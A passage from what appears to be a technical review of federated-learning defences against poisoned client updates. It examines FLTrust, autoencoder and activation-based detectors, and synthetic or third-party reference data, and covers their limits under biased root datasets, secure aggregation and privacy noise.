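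The network used for MNIST has about 140,000 weights if its convolutions use no padding. With 100 root examples, √(*d*/|*D*<sub>0</sub>|) is about 37 and Δ<sub>1</sub> is about 71*σ*<sub>1</sub>. Reducing Δ<sub>1</sub> to *σ*<sub>1</sub> would take about 500,000 examples, more than eight times the size of the MNIST training set. Under the bound, 500 examples would cut Δ<sub>1</sub> by more than half, but in the experiments, using more than 100 lowered the error only slightly.

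The theorem's statement also lacks a condition on the learning rate. If *α* is close to zero, the model barely moves, yet *ρ* stays above zero, so the bound implies that the distance to *w*\* shrinks by a fixed proportion every round.

More likely, 100 examples are enough because FLTrust does not need an accurate reference in all 140,000 directions. Suppose each example's gradient has independent noise of standard deviation *σ* in every coordinate. The error in the average over 100 examples then has length about 37*σ*. But apart from a factor common to all clients, a client's trust score depends only on the part of this error that lies along the client's own update, which is typically *σ*/√100 = 0.1*σ*. If the true gradient has length *σ* and an honest update is at 60 degrees to it, the true gradient's component along that update is 0.5*σ*, five times the error. The rest of the error lowers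 every client's cosine by the same factor, which cancels in the weighted average.

This argument holds only if the updates do not depend on the noise in the root dataset. An attacker who knows *g*<sub>0</sub> can align its updates with that noise. The argument also does not address bias, because a skewed dataset can shift the reference in the same directions in which clients differ.

### Poisoned and incomplete root datasets

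FLTrust also assumes that nobody has poisoned the root dataset. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it may not be robust otherwise, and that poisoned data could come from the internet or an insider. They propose keeping the dataset small enough for the service provider to collect and label on its own. They did not test FLTrust with a poisoned root dataset.

Xiao and colleagues tested corrupted root data with a method called BR-DRAG. It computes a reference *r* in each round much as FLTrust does, but it bends each client's update towards the reference where FLTrust would reduce its weight:

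$$v_i = (1-\lambda_i)\,\frac{\lVert r\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\, g_i + \lambda_i\, r, \qquad \lambda_i = c\,(1-\cos\theta_i)$$

Here *θ*<sub>i</sub> is the angle between the update and the reference, and *c* is 0.5 in the experiments. An update that points the same way as the reference keeps its direction. One at right angles becomes an equal mixture of itself and the reference, and one that points the opposite way is replaced by the reference. An honest client with unusual data therefore keeps some influence, whereas FLTrust might give it none. However, the reference now enters the global model directly, along with any bias it has.

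The default root dataset had 3,000 examples, 30 times as many as FLTrust's. Xiao and colleagues corrupted up to 10% of it with noise, and accuracy fell as the share rose. With 5% corrupted, BR-DRAG was still about as accurate as FLTrust with clean data. But random noise is more like an accident than an attack. The test does not cover an insider, who would choose the examples deliberately, perhaps to make a particular backdoor look normal.

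Another test removed three classes from the root dataset and left the clients' data unchanged. Accuracy fell again, but BR-DRAG still did better than FLTrust did with a complete root dataset. The test's severity is unclear because the dataset is given as CIFAR-100 in the paper's text but as CIFAR-10 in the figure's caption, so the missing classes could be 3% or 30% of the total.

### Missing classes and unfamiliar images

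Two other studies from 2026 varied the reference more widely. Shestakov, Aletov and Beznosikov, in *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization*, score each client by how well its gradient aligns with one computed on trusted images, minus a penalty for length. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, six of whom flipped their labels, and changed the 1,500 trusted images in several ways.

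| Trusted images | Best accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All ten classes, unaltered | 0.840 | 0.835 |
| Converted to greyscale | 0.831 | 0.831 |
| Strongly distorted | 0.761 | 0.761 |
| Five of the ten classes | 0.828 | 0.636 |
| Two of the ten classes | 0.160 | 0.102 |

Which classes the images covered mattered much more than how the images looked. With five classes, the model did well at first and then deteriorated, so a short experiment could have missed the problem. The number of images had a similar delayed effect. Accuracy peaked at about 0.84 with anything from 100 to 2,000 images, but with 1,000 or fewer it ended at only 0.62 to 0.68. In all these runs, the clients' data were IID and label-flipping was the only attack.

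Shestakov and colleagues also include the mismatch in their theory by assuming that the squared distance between the trusted gradient and the true one is at most *η*<sub>0</sub> + *η*<sub>1</sub>‖∇*f*‖², where ∇*f* is the gradient of the honest clients' average loss and *η*<sub>1</sub> is below 1. Their bound on the average squared gradient then contains the term 2*η*<sub>0</sub>/(1 − *η*<sub>1</sub> − *ε*²), where *ε* is the error from compressing the gradients. More rounds of training do not reduce this term. If *ε* is negligible, the term is 4*η*<sub>0</sub> when *η*<sub>1</sub> is 0.5 and 20*η*<sub>0</sub> when *η*<sub>1</sub> is 0.9.

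In *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave the server data that differed from the clients' data. For EMNIST, a set of handwritten letters and digits, the server had 900 images generated from a cursive font. For CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories, the server had 900 photographs from another collection, with none in the frog category. A model trained only on the server's data reached only about 22% accuracy on each task.

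They compared two filters. The angle filter rejects any update that points more than 90 degrees away from the server's update. The loss filter estimates how much each update would improve the model on the server's data and rejects the worst half. With both filters, the server combined the accepted updates by geometric median and then trained the global model a little on its own data.

In one EMNIST setting without attackers, accuracy was 85.5% with no filter, 84.5% with the loss filter and 61.1% with the angle filter. Mai and colleagues explain that the global model had become stuck at a point in the server's loss where the angle filter rejected the sampled clients' updates, so learning stopped. The loss filter always accepts half of the updates, so it cannot stall this way. When the server gave much less weight to training on its own data, the angle filter lowered accuracy by less than one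 percentage point.

When 60% of the clients in the same setting were malicious, accuracy was 79.6% with the loss filter and 6.8% without a filter. Even a badly matched reference can be valuable when most clients are malicious. But Mai and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so it is unclear whether the CIFAR-10 model still learned to recognise frogs.

Another way to address mismatch is to use several references. *FoggyTrust* (Rassou and Gonzalez, 2026) divides clients into groups with similar data and computes trust scores within each group on intermediate servers.

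### From one direction to a learned embedding

FLTrust compares whole updates, whereas a spectral detector compares embeddings, but this difference matters little when the embeddings are made by random projection. Shestakov and colleagues prove that such a projection preserves the inner product of two vectors *u* and *v* to within *ε*‖*u*‖‖*v*‖ with high probability. The number of dimensions it needs depends on *ε* and that probability, not on the size of the model. A biased root dataset should therefore affect a trust score computed after the projection much as it affects the original score.

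Li and colleagues make surrogate vectors by sampling coordinates at random, which has no such guarantee. When Shestakov and colleagues reduced real gradients to half their size, sampling distorted inner products by an average of about 0.20 relative to the vectors' lengths, while their random projections distorted them by 0.01 to 0.02. With gradients reduced to a tenth of their size and 60% of clients flipping labels, their defence reached an accuracy of 0.838 with a random projection and 0.546 with sampled coordinates.

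A learned embedding also depends on the reference because an autoencoder keeps the directions in which its reference updates vary. If the reference data contain no sevens, the updates may vary too little in the directions that matter for sevens for the autoencoder to learn them, and honest clients with many sevens would have large reconstruction errors. FLTrust would lower such a client's weight, but a detector with a threshold could remove the client altogether. The 2020 detector's mean threshold adjusts if a shifted reference raises every client's error equally, but not if it raises some honest clients' errors more than others'.

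FLTrust's success with 100 examples is unlikely to carry over to an autoencoder, which needs many vectors that show how normal updates vary, while FLTrust needs only one rough direction per round. FLTrust also computes its direction from the current global model, so the bias experiments measure only the effect of the wrong distribution. A detector trained in advance is also affected by reference updates from the wrong stage of training. When Shestakov and colleagues trained a model centrally on 1,500 trusted images, its accuracy never exceeded about 0.61, whereas the federated model reached 0.84 with the same images as its reference. An autoencoder trained on updates from the central model would have no examples of updates from a model as accurate as the one it had to protect.

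## Why federated deployments seldom have suitable reference data

The 2020 detector works only if the server has a public dataset on which to train a model like the global one. Li and colleagues write that servers generally have one in practice, and that engineers need a public dataset to design the neural network anyway. If they are right, the detector requires no extra data.

Cao and colleagues argue that reference data are cheap because FLTrust needs only about 100 examples, which a company can often afford to collect and label by hand. For digit recognition, the company could hire people to label some images. They say Google has its own employees type on the Gboard keyboard to create the reference data for next-word prediction.

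Engineers do use stand-in data. *Federated Learning Of Out-Of-Vocabulary Words* (2019) describes a model that helps Gboard learn words missing from its dictionary. Before the model ran on phones, its developers simulated federated training on public Reddit comments, using the user ID on each comment to treat every Reddit user as a client. A server could use such a dataset to produce reference updates that differ from one another the way clients' updates do, which ordinary central training cannot provide. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) reports that Google also trains some Gboard language models on C4, a public collection of web text, before federated training begins. Google Research's *Synthetic and federated* describes using large language models to generate text that mimics what users type.

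Data good enough for designing a model may be a poor guide to normal updates. *Applied Federated Learning* (2018) describes a Gboard model that decides whether to show a search suggestion, such as a nearby restaurant. Its developers never had access to the training data. They used synthetic data to check the design and choose rough settings such as the learning rate. The synthetic data reflected only a few basic statistics, including the overall click rate and an expectation that some users would click more than others. They also tested the model on a handful of donated and hand-made examples.

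This was enough to design a working model, so developers do not always need a public dataset. However, a detector trained on the same synthetic data would mostly learn the developers' guesses about their users. Engineers also do not need central data to test the finished model. Google AI's *Building better products with on-device data and privacy by default* explains that some phones can test a model while others train it.

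### Where Gboard's central data came from

Cao and colleagues cite a post on Google's research blog, *Federated Learning* (McMahan and Ramage, 2017), for the claim about Google's employees. The post does not mention employees typing or a root dataset. It describes developing, training and evaluating models with no direct access to raw data and no labelling of it. Google was then testing search suggestions, and the post mentions better language models only as a future hope. Google may have collected text from employees, but this source does not show it.

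*Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction* (2018), Google's paper on next-word prediction, describes another source of central data. Some Gboard users had agreed to share snippets of what they typed in Google's apps. Google removed identifying information from the snippets and trained a model on about 7.5 billion sentences to compare with a federated one. Volunteers still contribute, and Google's *Learn how Gboard gets better* tells people who dictate to the keyboard that they can choose to donate snippets.

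Google therefore had far more than 100 examples, but they did not match the text on users' phones. Web input made up 35% of the donated text but only 5% of the text on phones. Social media apps supplied 16% of the text on phones but do not appear as a category in the donated text. The donated text also came only from Google's own apps, and Google had cut it into short phrases. According to the 2018 account, the text on phones more accurately represents what people type, and public datasets often fail to match it.

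Donated text is also less trustworthy than employees' text would be. Anyone who can install the keyboard can volunteer, including an attacker. If many people donated billions of sentences, a few malicious volunteers would have little effect on common phrases, but they could supply most of the examples of a rare one.

### Private records and labels that come from use

Few organisations have as many volunteers as Google. Cao and colleagues mention that WeBank predicts credit risk with federated learning, and that more than ten pharmaceutical companies have used it for drug discovery in a project called MELLODDY. Banks have legal duties to protect their customers' records, and drug companies have commercial reasons to keep their test results secret. If the server's operator could obtain a representative sample of this data, there would be much less reason to federate. Public substitutes are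 likely to lack the data that make the project worthwhile. For instance, a public list of chemical compounds cannot include those that a company has never disclosed.

In other deployments, only the user can create the label. Each time Gboard shows a search suggestion, the phone records whether the user clicked or ignored it. The model predicts that choice from the user's past clicks, the day of the week, the hour and a score for how well the suggestion fits the text. Hired workers can't label this data as they could images of handwritten digits, because they don't know whether a particular user would have tapped on a suggested restaurant in the middle of a chat.

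*Applied Federated Learning* lists labels that arise from user interaction as one sign that a task suits the method. McMahan and Ramage give recognising dog breeds from carefully labelled examples as a problem that federated learning cannot solve. Hand labelling is therefore easiest for the tasks that least need federated learning, including digit recognition, which most of the experiments on these defences use.

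A company could pay people to use the keyboard normally and record their clicks, but clicks are rare. If users click on 2% of suggestions, a random sample of 100 suggestions contains two clicks on average and has about a 13% chance (0.98<sup>100</sup>) of containing none. Next-word prediction avoids this problem because each word in any text is the label for the words before it.

### Unexpected clients and changing data

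A server can also have good data from a different population than the one that trains the model. Google meant to train the search-suggestion model on phones in the United States and Canada, and selected phones by language setting. Many phones in India default to US English, so they joined too. *Applied Federated Learning* calls them an unexpected population, and Google corrected the selection only in later versions.

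The mix of clients also changed during the day. Phones trained only while idle, charging and on an unmetered connection, which mostly happens at night. During the North American day, the available phones were often in India, where it was evening, or possibly older phones that needed charging more often. The model's error on clients' data rose during the day and fell at night.

If the server had used a perfect sample of American users as its reference, Indian users' updates would probably have had larger reconstruction errors. The 2020 detector's threshold rises with the average error, so it would have been higher by day, when each round included many Indian users' phones. At night, when these phones were a small minority, the detector would have been more likely to remove their updates, so the same honest phone could pass or fail depending on the hour.

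Other changes are permanent. People start to use new names and slang, and Google Research's *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* describes how Google looks for these words on users' devices rather than in public text. Phones also delete old training examples after a set time, at least in the search-suggestion system, so new data replace old data on the clients but not in a stored root dataset. When a new word first spreads, honest updates would change weights that the reference updates do not. A backdoor triggered by a rare word also changes weights that the reference updates do not.

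A bank faces a slower version of this problem. Loans from years of steady growth may be a poor guide to who will default in a recession. The bank can label newer loans only after borrowers have repaid or defaulted, and by then the detector may already have rejected updates from the first branches or partner banks affected by the recession.

### A new detector for every model

Li and colleagues had to train a separate detector for each of their three tasks because an autoencoder takes specific weights from one network as its input. If engineers add a layer or change the vocabulary, those weights may no longer exist or may serve a different function, and the server has to repeat the central training.

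Collecting reference data for three tasks is manageable, but Gboard has many more. By February 2023, Google had used federated learning with privacy guarantees to train language models for ten languages or regional varieties, from Norwegian to Indian English, and was updating its models for all the others. Zhang, Ramage and colleagues also describe models that decide when to correct a typing error. The smallest has about 1,000 weights, and the language models have about 3 million. Each model would need its own reference data, since a reference in US English would be of little use for Norwegian.

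Central training can also be a large job. Google's centrally trained next-word model needed 150 million training steps. Saving all 1.4 million of its weights after every step, at four bytes each, would take about 840 terabytes, and saving only a surrogate vector of 3,000 weights would take 1.8 terabytes. In practice, a server would save the weights from only a small selection of steps, but it would still have to do the training. Federated training of the same network took four to five days.

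FLTrust needs far fewer resources and adapts to a new network without extra work, but someone still has to collect suitable examples for every task and language and replace them when they go out of date.

### Phones compared with hospitals and banks

Google's 2018 next-word experiment involved 1.5 million phones, with 100 to 500 updates in each round. In the search-suggestion system, a phone joining a round gave the name of its group but nothing that identified the phone or its user. According to Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, Google's current safeguards include a token that helps keep out networks of fake clients. The token contains no device identifier, and the service discards it before combining the updates.

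These rules protect users, but they leave a detector with little information. The server cannot ask a suspicious client about its update or recognise the client when it returns. If the operator asks a random sample of users for their data, those who agree may differ from those who refuse.

Ten hospitals or banks training a model together, however, know one another and can sign a contract. They could each contribute a few records to a shared root dataset, investigate an odd update together, and expel a member that cheats. An attacker would also find it harder to enroll a fake hospital than a fake phone.

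However, each institution is more distinctive than a typical phone user. *Security and Privacy Preserving Deep Learning* (2020) notes that medical datasets are biased in their patients, instruments and clinical specialties. If one of ten hospitals treats only children and the root dataset contains only adults, that hospital's updates may look abnormal in every round. Excluding it would remove a tenth of the clients and perhaps every child in the data. In a round with a thousand phones, a phone with unusual data would probably have at least one other phone with similar data.

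Contributions from members also bring back the problem of trust. A malicious bank that supplies a tenth of the root dataset helps define what counts as normal. The other members could inspect its records only if the contract allows them to see the private data that members agreed not to share.

There is plenty of public text for phone keyboards, but the operator does not know who the clients are. Institutions know who the clients are and can negotiate, but they may have no public data that resemble their own.

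### Published criticism of the assumption

Zhai, Ren and colleagues (2022), who built a later detector, object to training an autoencoder on test data in *Byzantine-robust federated learning via credibility assessment on non-IID data*, arguing that a server could hardly obtain a dataset that covers almost all of the clients' distributions. They also doubt that a test set, which is a tiny part of the whole, can be used to judge the rest accurately.

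The first objection is stronger than the second. FLTrust showed that a small sample can work well if it is representative, but 100 random examples can't cover a thousand kinds of client.

In *FL-CLEANER*, Ben Ghali, Coatrieux and Bellafqira (2025) call it "quite unrealistic" to train the autoencoder on an entire dataset held by the server, because the server most likely would not have that much training data. They object to the amount of data that the 2020 detector needs, but accept that a server can have a little, and their defence gives it a sample of the test set.

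Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *FL-OA* that privacy rules make root datasets hard to build, because the server cannot take samples from users' devices. They propose that a second company hold the data and check the updates. This helps if some company already has suitable data, but the proposal does not explain how that company obtained the data under the same rules. The server also has to forward every client's update to the second company, so more people could inspect it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that in practice root data differ from the data on devices, which makes malicious updates harder to detect.

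All three critics still rely on some outside or shared data. Zhai and colleagues first train their detector on a related dataset and ask every client to give the server a little of its private data. The disagreement is therefore about how much suitable data a server can get and how closely it must match the clients' data. None of the critics bases their argument on a count of the data real operators hold, and an operator can hold billions of examples, as Google did with donated text.

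### If the data are good enough, why federate?

Any defence that uses reference data seems to face a dilemma. Without data much like the clients', the server cannot define normal updates well, but with such data it could train the model itself, without federated learning or the risk of malicious clients.

FLTrust shows that a small representative sample can serve as a reference even if it is too small to replace the clients' data. With 100 root images, the server could identify which updates pointed in roughly the right direction. A model trained on those images alone had an error of 21% on MNIST-0.5, compared with 5% when the clients contributed.

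This answer only partly applies to the 2020 detector, which needs enough data for a complete central training run. For MNIST, the server had the 10,000 test images, and the clients together had 60,000 images. Li and colleagues do not report how accurate the centrally trained models were, so it is unclear how much accuracy the clients added.

In Google's next-word prediction experiment, the server had a large amount of donated text that would have made unusually rich reference data. However, a model trained centrally on this text did almost as well as the federated model, so the text could nearly have replaced the clients' data. On text from users' phones, the central model's first guess was right 15.0% of the time, compared with 15.8% for the federated model. With real users, the gap was smaller, at 5.76% and 5.82% by a stricter measure. Part of the gap may come from the different training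 algorithms.

The clients' data were still more useful per sentence. The federated model processed 600 million sentences, less than a tenth as many as the central model, and did at least as well on users' phones. A company may also choose federated learning so that it can stop storing what people type, and keeping a large archive of typed text for a detector would defeat that purpose.

Pre-training a model on public data can make them less useful as a reference. Suppose a model has a single weight *w*, the loss on public text is ½*w*², and the loss on users' text is ½(*w* − 1)². Pre-training ends at *w* = 0, where the average update from the public text is zero and so has no direction. Once the clients have moved the weight to 0.1, training on the public text moves it back towards 0, while every honest client moves it towards 1. FLTrust would then give all the honest clients a trust score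 of zero. In a real network, the two kinds of text would move many weights in the same direction and others in opposite directions. But the angle filter that Mai and colleagues tested stalled in a similar way when the server's data and the clients' data pulled the model in different directions.

### When the server cannot inspect individual updates

Even good reference data are useful only if the server can see individual updates to compare with them. Operators have a strong reason to hide those updates, because an update can reveal the data it was trained on. Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, attacked the kind of federated training that Gboard uses for next-word prediction. They recovered the words a user had typed, with high accuracy, and could often reconstruct whole sentences. Training on small batches and adding noise on the phone did not prevent this.

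Secure aggregation hides updates behind random numbers called masks. Each pair of clients agrees on a mask that the server does not know. One client adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so all the masks cancel in the sum. With three clients and one weight, it might look like this:

| Client | Real update | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | 2 | +70 − 20 | 52 |
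| B, honest | 3 | −70 + 45 | −22 |
| C, malicious | −50 | +20 − 45 | −75 |
| Sum | −45 | 0 | −45 |

The sum is correct, but the three numbers the server receives do not help it identify who sent −50. In practice, the masks can take any value in the protocol's range, so each masked number looks random. An autoencoder given these numbers would measure the size of the masks, so an honest client would be as likely to look abnormal as a malicious one.

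The server can still examine the sum. PCA projection is linear, so the embedding of the summed updates equals the sum of their embeddings. If the total lies far outside the benign subspace, the server can tell that something is wrong but not which client is responsible, so it can only accept or discard the whole round. An attacker that joined every round could then stop training. A non-linear autoencoder is less suited to this check because its reconstruction error for a sum does not equal the sum of the separate errors.

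In their 2019 paper, Li and colleagues state that their approach also applies to updates with additive masks, with privacy noise, or inside secure hardware, but they do not demonstrate this. Their method and experiments cover only unencrypted updates, and they left masks and noise to a later "full version". The 2020 paper does not test the detector under masking either.

The detector, as described in 2019, cannot work with masked updates because it computes a separate reconstruction error for each client. It would need an additional cryptographic protocol to compute these errors without revealing the updates. Such protocols are possible in principle, but running a neural network inside one for every client would take far more computation than adding up masked updates.

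### Privacy noise and secure hardware

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can change the trained model, usually by capping each client's contribution and adding random noise. DP-FTRL, Google's main method for language models, adds the noise after the server has combined the updates, so the noise itself does not interfere with a detector that checks them. In other systems, each client adds noise before sending its update, so the detector has to work with noisy updates.

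Suppose honest reconstruction errors have a standard deviation of 1 in each of 3,000 sampled coordinates, and a malicious client shifts every coordinate by 0.5. Its squared error rises by 750 on average. Honest squared errors are about 3,000, give or take 77, so the attack stands out. If every client adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 5, honest squared errors grow to about 78,000, give or take 2,014. The attack still adds only about 750, which is less than half of that variation. Averaging over many clients removes most of the noise from the global model, but the detector has to judge individual updates before they are averaged.

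*Autoencoder for Detecting Malicious Updates in Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2024) examines how well reconstruction errors identify bad updates after clients have added privacy noise. If the noise is small, a detector may still catch crude attacks such as sign-flipping. As the noise increases, attacks that stay close to honest updates would be the first to go undetected.

Google combined these protections in a next-word model for US English, launched in June 2023. The model used DP-FTRL together with secure aggregation and a little noise from each phone. Zhang, Ramage and colleagues report that, with the updates hidden in this way, it was as accurate as the previous model and had a stronger privacy guarantee. They measure the guarantee by *ρ*, which is lower when one user's data have less influence. It fell from 1.31 to 0.25, partly because of better pre-training and limits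 on how often a phone could take part.

Even without secure aggregation, Google's service combines updates immediately and gives nobody access to individual ones. The 2020 detector would need changes to fit this design, because its threshold is the average error of the whole round and the server would have to keep every update until the last one arrived. A fixed threshold would let the server check each update on arrival and then add or discard it, but the operator would need reliable reference data to set that threshold.

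Secure hardware could let a detector run without exposing updates to the company's staff. Phones would send encrypted updates to a protected part of a processor, which would decrypt them, run the detector and release only the combined result. This is the most plausible part of the claim that Li and colleagues made in 2019. Zhang, Ramage and colleagues discuss such hardware as a future place to combine updates, and Google Research describes using it for other server-side processing of Gboard data, but neither describes running a poisoning detector inside it. Engineers would also find it hard to investigate false alarms, because they could not open a rejected update to learn whether it came from an attacker or from someone who types unusually.

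## Detection with a small, borrowed or generated reference

Ben Ghali, Coatrieux and Bellafqira objected to training a detector on an entire dataset at the server, so they built FL-CLEANER to work with about 250 labelled images. It is the closest successor to the 2020 detector. The server still trains a model centrally and judges clients by an autoencoder's reconstruction error, but the autoencoder now receives activations instead of sampled weights. Activations are the numbers that a layer of the network outputs when the network processes an image.

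### Comparing what the models do

Two of the three researchers had tried this idea a year earlier in *FedCAM* (Bellafqira, Coatrieux and colleagues, 2024), using 100 images and a digit-reading network with 235,146 weights. They recorded the activations of the network's second-to-last layer, which gave 128 numbers per image, one for each unit. Almost every weight helps determine these numbers, whereas a random sample of weights can miss a small change.

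The exceptions are the 1,290 weights of the last layer, which come after the recorded activations. An attacker could swap the last-layer weights for the digit three with those for the digit eight. This would make the model confuse the two digits without changing its recorded activations.

FL-CLEANER works as follows:

1. Before federated training, the server trains a copy of the model on its 250 or so images.
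2. After a few warm-up epochs (passes over the images), it starts to record the activations.
3. It subtracts the geometric median of the recorded activations from each of them.
4. It trains a conditional variational autoencoder on the differences. "Conditional" means that the network also receives each image's label, so it can learn separately what is normal for a three and for a seven.
5. In each federated round, it runs every client's model on the same images, subtracts the geometric median across clients, and computes each client's reconstruction error.

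If *F*<sub>k</sub> stands for the activations of client *k*'s model, the autoencoder therefore receives

$$\hat F_k = F_k - \mathrm{GeoMed}(F_1, \dots, F_n)$$

Subtracting the median addresses a weakness of the 2020 detector, which compares updates from every stage of federated training with a fixed reference. Suppose a unit's activation for some image is 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in three clients' models early in training, and 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 much later. An autoencoder trained on values near 1 would reconstruct the later ones poorly. But the deviations from the median are −0.1, 0 and 0.1 both times, because the subtraction removes the change that all the clients share.

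The deviations can still change in size as honest clients come to agree more or less. The autoencoder is also trained on differences between epochs of one model, but during detection it is given differences between clients. The geometric median is a safe centre only while most clients are honest. If attackers with similar models form the majority, the median lies among their models and the honest clients deviate from it.

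### Looking for a gap in the errors

FedCAM removes every client whose error is above the mean, so it raises the same kind of false alarms as the 2020 detector. FL-CLEANER accepts clients in order of increasing error until it reaches a gap between consecutive errors larger than 30% of their whole range, and rejects every client beyond that gap.

Suppose six clients have errors of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 4.0 and 5.0. The range is 4.0, so a gap must exceed 1.2. The first three gaps are at most 0.2 and the fourth is 2.6, so the server accepts the first four clients and rejects the other two. A threshold at the mean error, 2.28, would give the same result. If the errors were instead 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5, every gap would be 0.1, below the new threshold of 0.15, and the server would accept everyone. The mean threshold would remove three clients.

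The rule needs a reasonable number of clients. If honest errors are spread uniformly at random, the chance that some gap exceeds 0.3 of the range is about 50% with ten clients, 3% with 20 and practically zero with 100. The rule rejects an honest client whose error is far above all the others, however many clients there are.

One extreme attacker can still hide another from this rule. If the last of the six errors is 100 instead of 5.0, the range is 99 and a gap must exceed 29.7, so the server rejects only the client at 100 and accepts the attacker at 4.0. Applying the rule again to the remaining clients would catch the second attacker. Repetition is safer here than with the mean threshold, because a large round of honest clients usually has no gap large enough to trigger a rejection, and the process stops.

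Ben Ghali and colleagues tested FL-CLEANER on MNIST and FashionMNIST with non-IID data and 100 clients, 30 of them malicious. It detected every untargeted attacker. Its clearest improvement over the 2020 detector is that it removed fewer than 1% of honest clients when there was no attack, whereas a mean threshold removes about half.

FedCAM's tests were easier, with digits spread evenly over 1,000 clients, of which the server selected 50 per round. When 10% or 30% of clients were malicious, accuracy stayed close to that of a run without attacks. One of the attacks was a backdoor that made the model classify eights as threes when the image contained a white square of 10 × 10 pixels. FedCAM blocked it from the start of training. The server's images contain no such square, so learning the backdoor must also have changed how the attackers' models processed ordinary images. An attacker could try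 to avoid this by penalising changes in activations on its own ordinary images, but Bellafqira and colleagues did not test this.

Both detectors reduce the number of examples the server needs, but the images still have to be unpoisoned, correctly labelled and similar to the clients' data. The experiments for both used images from the benchmark's test set, so they do not show what happens when the reference images differ from the clients' data. Such a difference might do less harm than in FLTrust, since every client's model processes the same images and the median removes any effect they have on all the models. But if the images include no sevens, for example, the server cannot check how a client's model handles them.

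### Test data from the clients' own generators

A server with no data could generate some using models trained by its clients. In *FedGuard* (Chelli, Prigent and colleagues, 2023), each client trains the shared model and a conditional variational autoencoder for images on its private data. It sends the server the shared model and the autoencoder's decoder, which generates a new image from a label and some random numbers. The server uses the decoders to produce a labelled test set, evaluates every client's model on it, and leaves the models that do badly out of the average.

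FedGuard needs no outside data or central training, and it works from the first round. Its test set can reflect the data clients hold. The server measures how well each model performs instead of comparing its update with a reference, so it does not have to imitate the clients' training. With 100 clients, up to half of them malicious, FedGuard withstood label flipping, sign-flipping, additive noise and attacks that set all weights to the same value.

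However, the server now relies on the clients for correctly labelled, unpoisoned test images. Suppose ten clients each supply a tenth of the images, and four malicious ones send decoders that draw good digits with the wrong labels. An honest model that reads 95% of digits correctly scores about 57%, because its correct answers on the mislabelled images count as errors. A malicious model trained on the same wrong labels scores about 38%, so the server can still tell them apart. With six malicious clients, the honest model scores about 38% and the malicious one about 57%.

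When data are non-IID, a client with only threes and eights cannot train a decoder to draw a seven, so the server would have to know which labels to request from each client. The model this client submits may also have become worse at sevens during local training, and would then score badly on other clients' images even though the client is honest. Backdoors are hard to expose with this test because the generated images are unlikely to contain the trigger.

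Clients also have to train and upload a second network, which Bellafqira and colleagues consider a significant burden. They warn that the generated images could reveal private information. A decoder trained on one person's photographs may produce images close to the originals, and secure aggregation cannot hide the decoder because the server needs each one separately.

*FedFG* (2026) reduces the exposure by generating features, the internal numbers that a network computes from an image, instead of images. The server averages the clients' generators into one, draws features with random labels, and runs every client's classifier on them. It checks the answers and also compares the clients' predicted probabilities *p* and *q* by the Hellinger distance:

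$$H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\,\lVert \sqrt p - \sqrt q\, \rVert$$

The distance is 0 when two classifiers make identical predictions and 1 when no class gets a nonzero probability from both. If one classifier gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the distance is 0.63. A client whose predictions lie far from the others' is treated as suspect. The method's weak point is that the server averages the clients' generators before it has filtered out any clients, so an attacker that can alter its own generator could make the test unreliable for every client.

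### Data the server generates itself

The server could instead generate test data from the global model it already has. In *Robust Federated Learning Against Poisoning Attacks* (2025), the server trains a conditional generative adversarial network, which consists of a generator trained on feedback from a second network. The training is guided only by the global model, and the server then checks clients' updates on the generated examples. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025) describes SafeFL, in which the server builds a synthetic dataset from a series of past global models. It then separates malicious from benign clients by how their models behave on that dataset.

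Both methods avoid data collection but depend on a global model that is already reasonably good and not yet poisoned. In the first rounds, the model has learned little about the task, so data derived from it carry little information. If an attacker has already trained the model to confuse two classes, the generated examples may contain the same confusion, and honest clients' updates that correct it could look anomalous.

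Large pre-trained generators avoid this circle because they learned from other data. Alharbi, Kerim and colleagues (2026), in *SD-CSFL*, make reference images with Stable Diffusion V2, which draws pictures from text descriptions, combined with the language model ChatGPT-3.5. The server scores clients using entropy, a measure of how uncertain a model's prediction is:

$$-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Here *p*<sub>c</sub> is the probability the model gives to class *c*. The entropy is 0 if the model gives all the probability to one class and 2.30 if it gives ten classes equal probability. A poisoned update can make a model's predictions unusually uncertain or confident.

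*SD-CSFL* sets the cut-off by conformal prediction, which takes a percentile of the scores of examples assumed to be normal. If the cut-off is the 95th percentile, about 5% of normal cases exceed it, whatever the shape of the distribution. This improves on a mean threshold, but the 5% applies only if honest clients' scores are distributed like the reference scores. Generated images that are cleaner or simpler than the clients' photographs could break that condition. The cut-off changes from round to round, which may help with drift but cannot make up for content missing from the generated images.

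Large generators can produce as many examples as the server needs, and clients cannot poison them directly. The server still depends on the generator to produce examples that match their labels and cover the variety in the clients' data. A generator can plausibly do this for photographs of cars and birds, but it is less likely to do so for a drug company's unpublished test results, which no public model has been trained on.

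Much federated data consists of tables, such as loan records. *GuardFed*, a different method from FedGuard, generates tables with a Gaussian copula, which separates the distribution of each column from the way the columns vary together. In the standard procedure, the server converts every column to a normal distribution, estimates the correlations, draws new correlated normal values, and converts them back. The synthetic loan records then have realistic incomes and debts, and a realistic relationship between the two.

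The server has to fit a copula to some real records, and 10,000 synthetic loans made from 100 real ones contain no more information than the 100. If all the real loans date from years of growth, the synthetic ones will reflect only those conditions too. The method helps when the server has too few examples, but the real records must still come from the right distribution.

### A root dataset held by another company

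In each round of FL-OA, proposed by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, the company that holds the root dataset trains the current global model on that data, using the same procedure as the clients. The company then scores and rescales the clients' updates much as FLTrust does, and the server averages the rescaled updates.

Unlike FLTrust, FL-OA computes the cosine with the reference update from only the 30% of coordinates in each client's update that look most important. For client *k* and coordinate *j*, importance is

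$$I_k[j] = |u_k[j]| + \frac{\big|\,|u_k[j]| - m[j]\,\big|}{m[j]}$$

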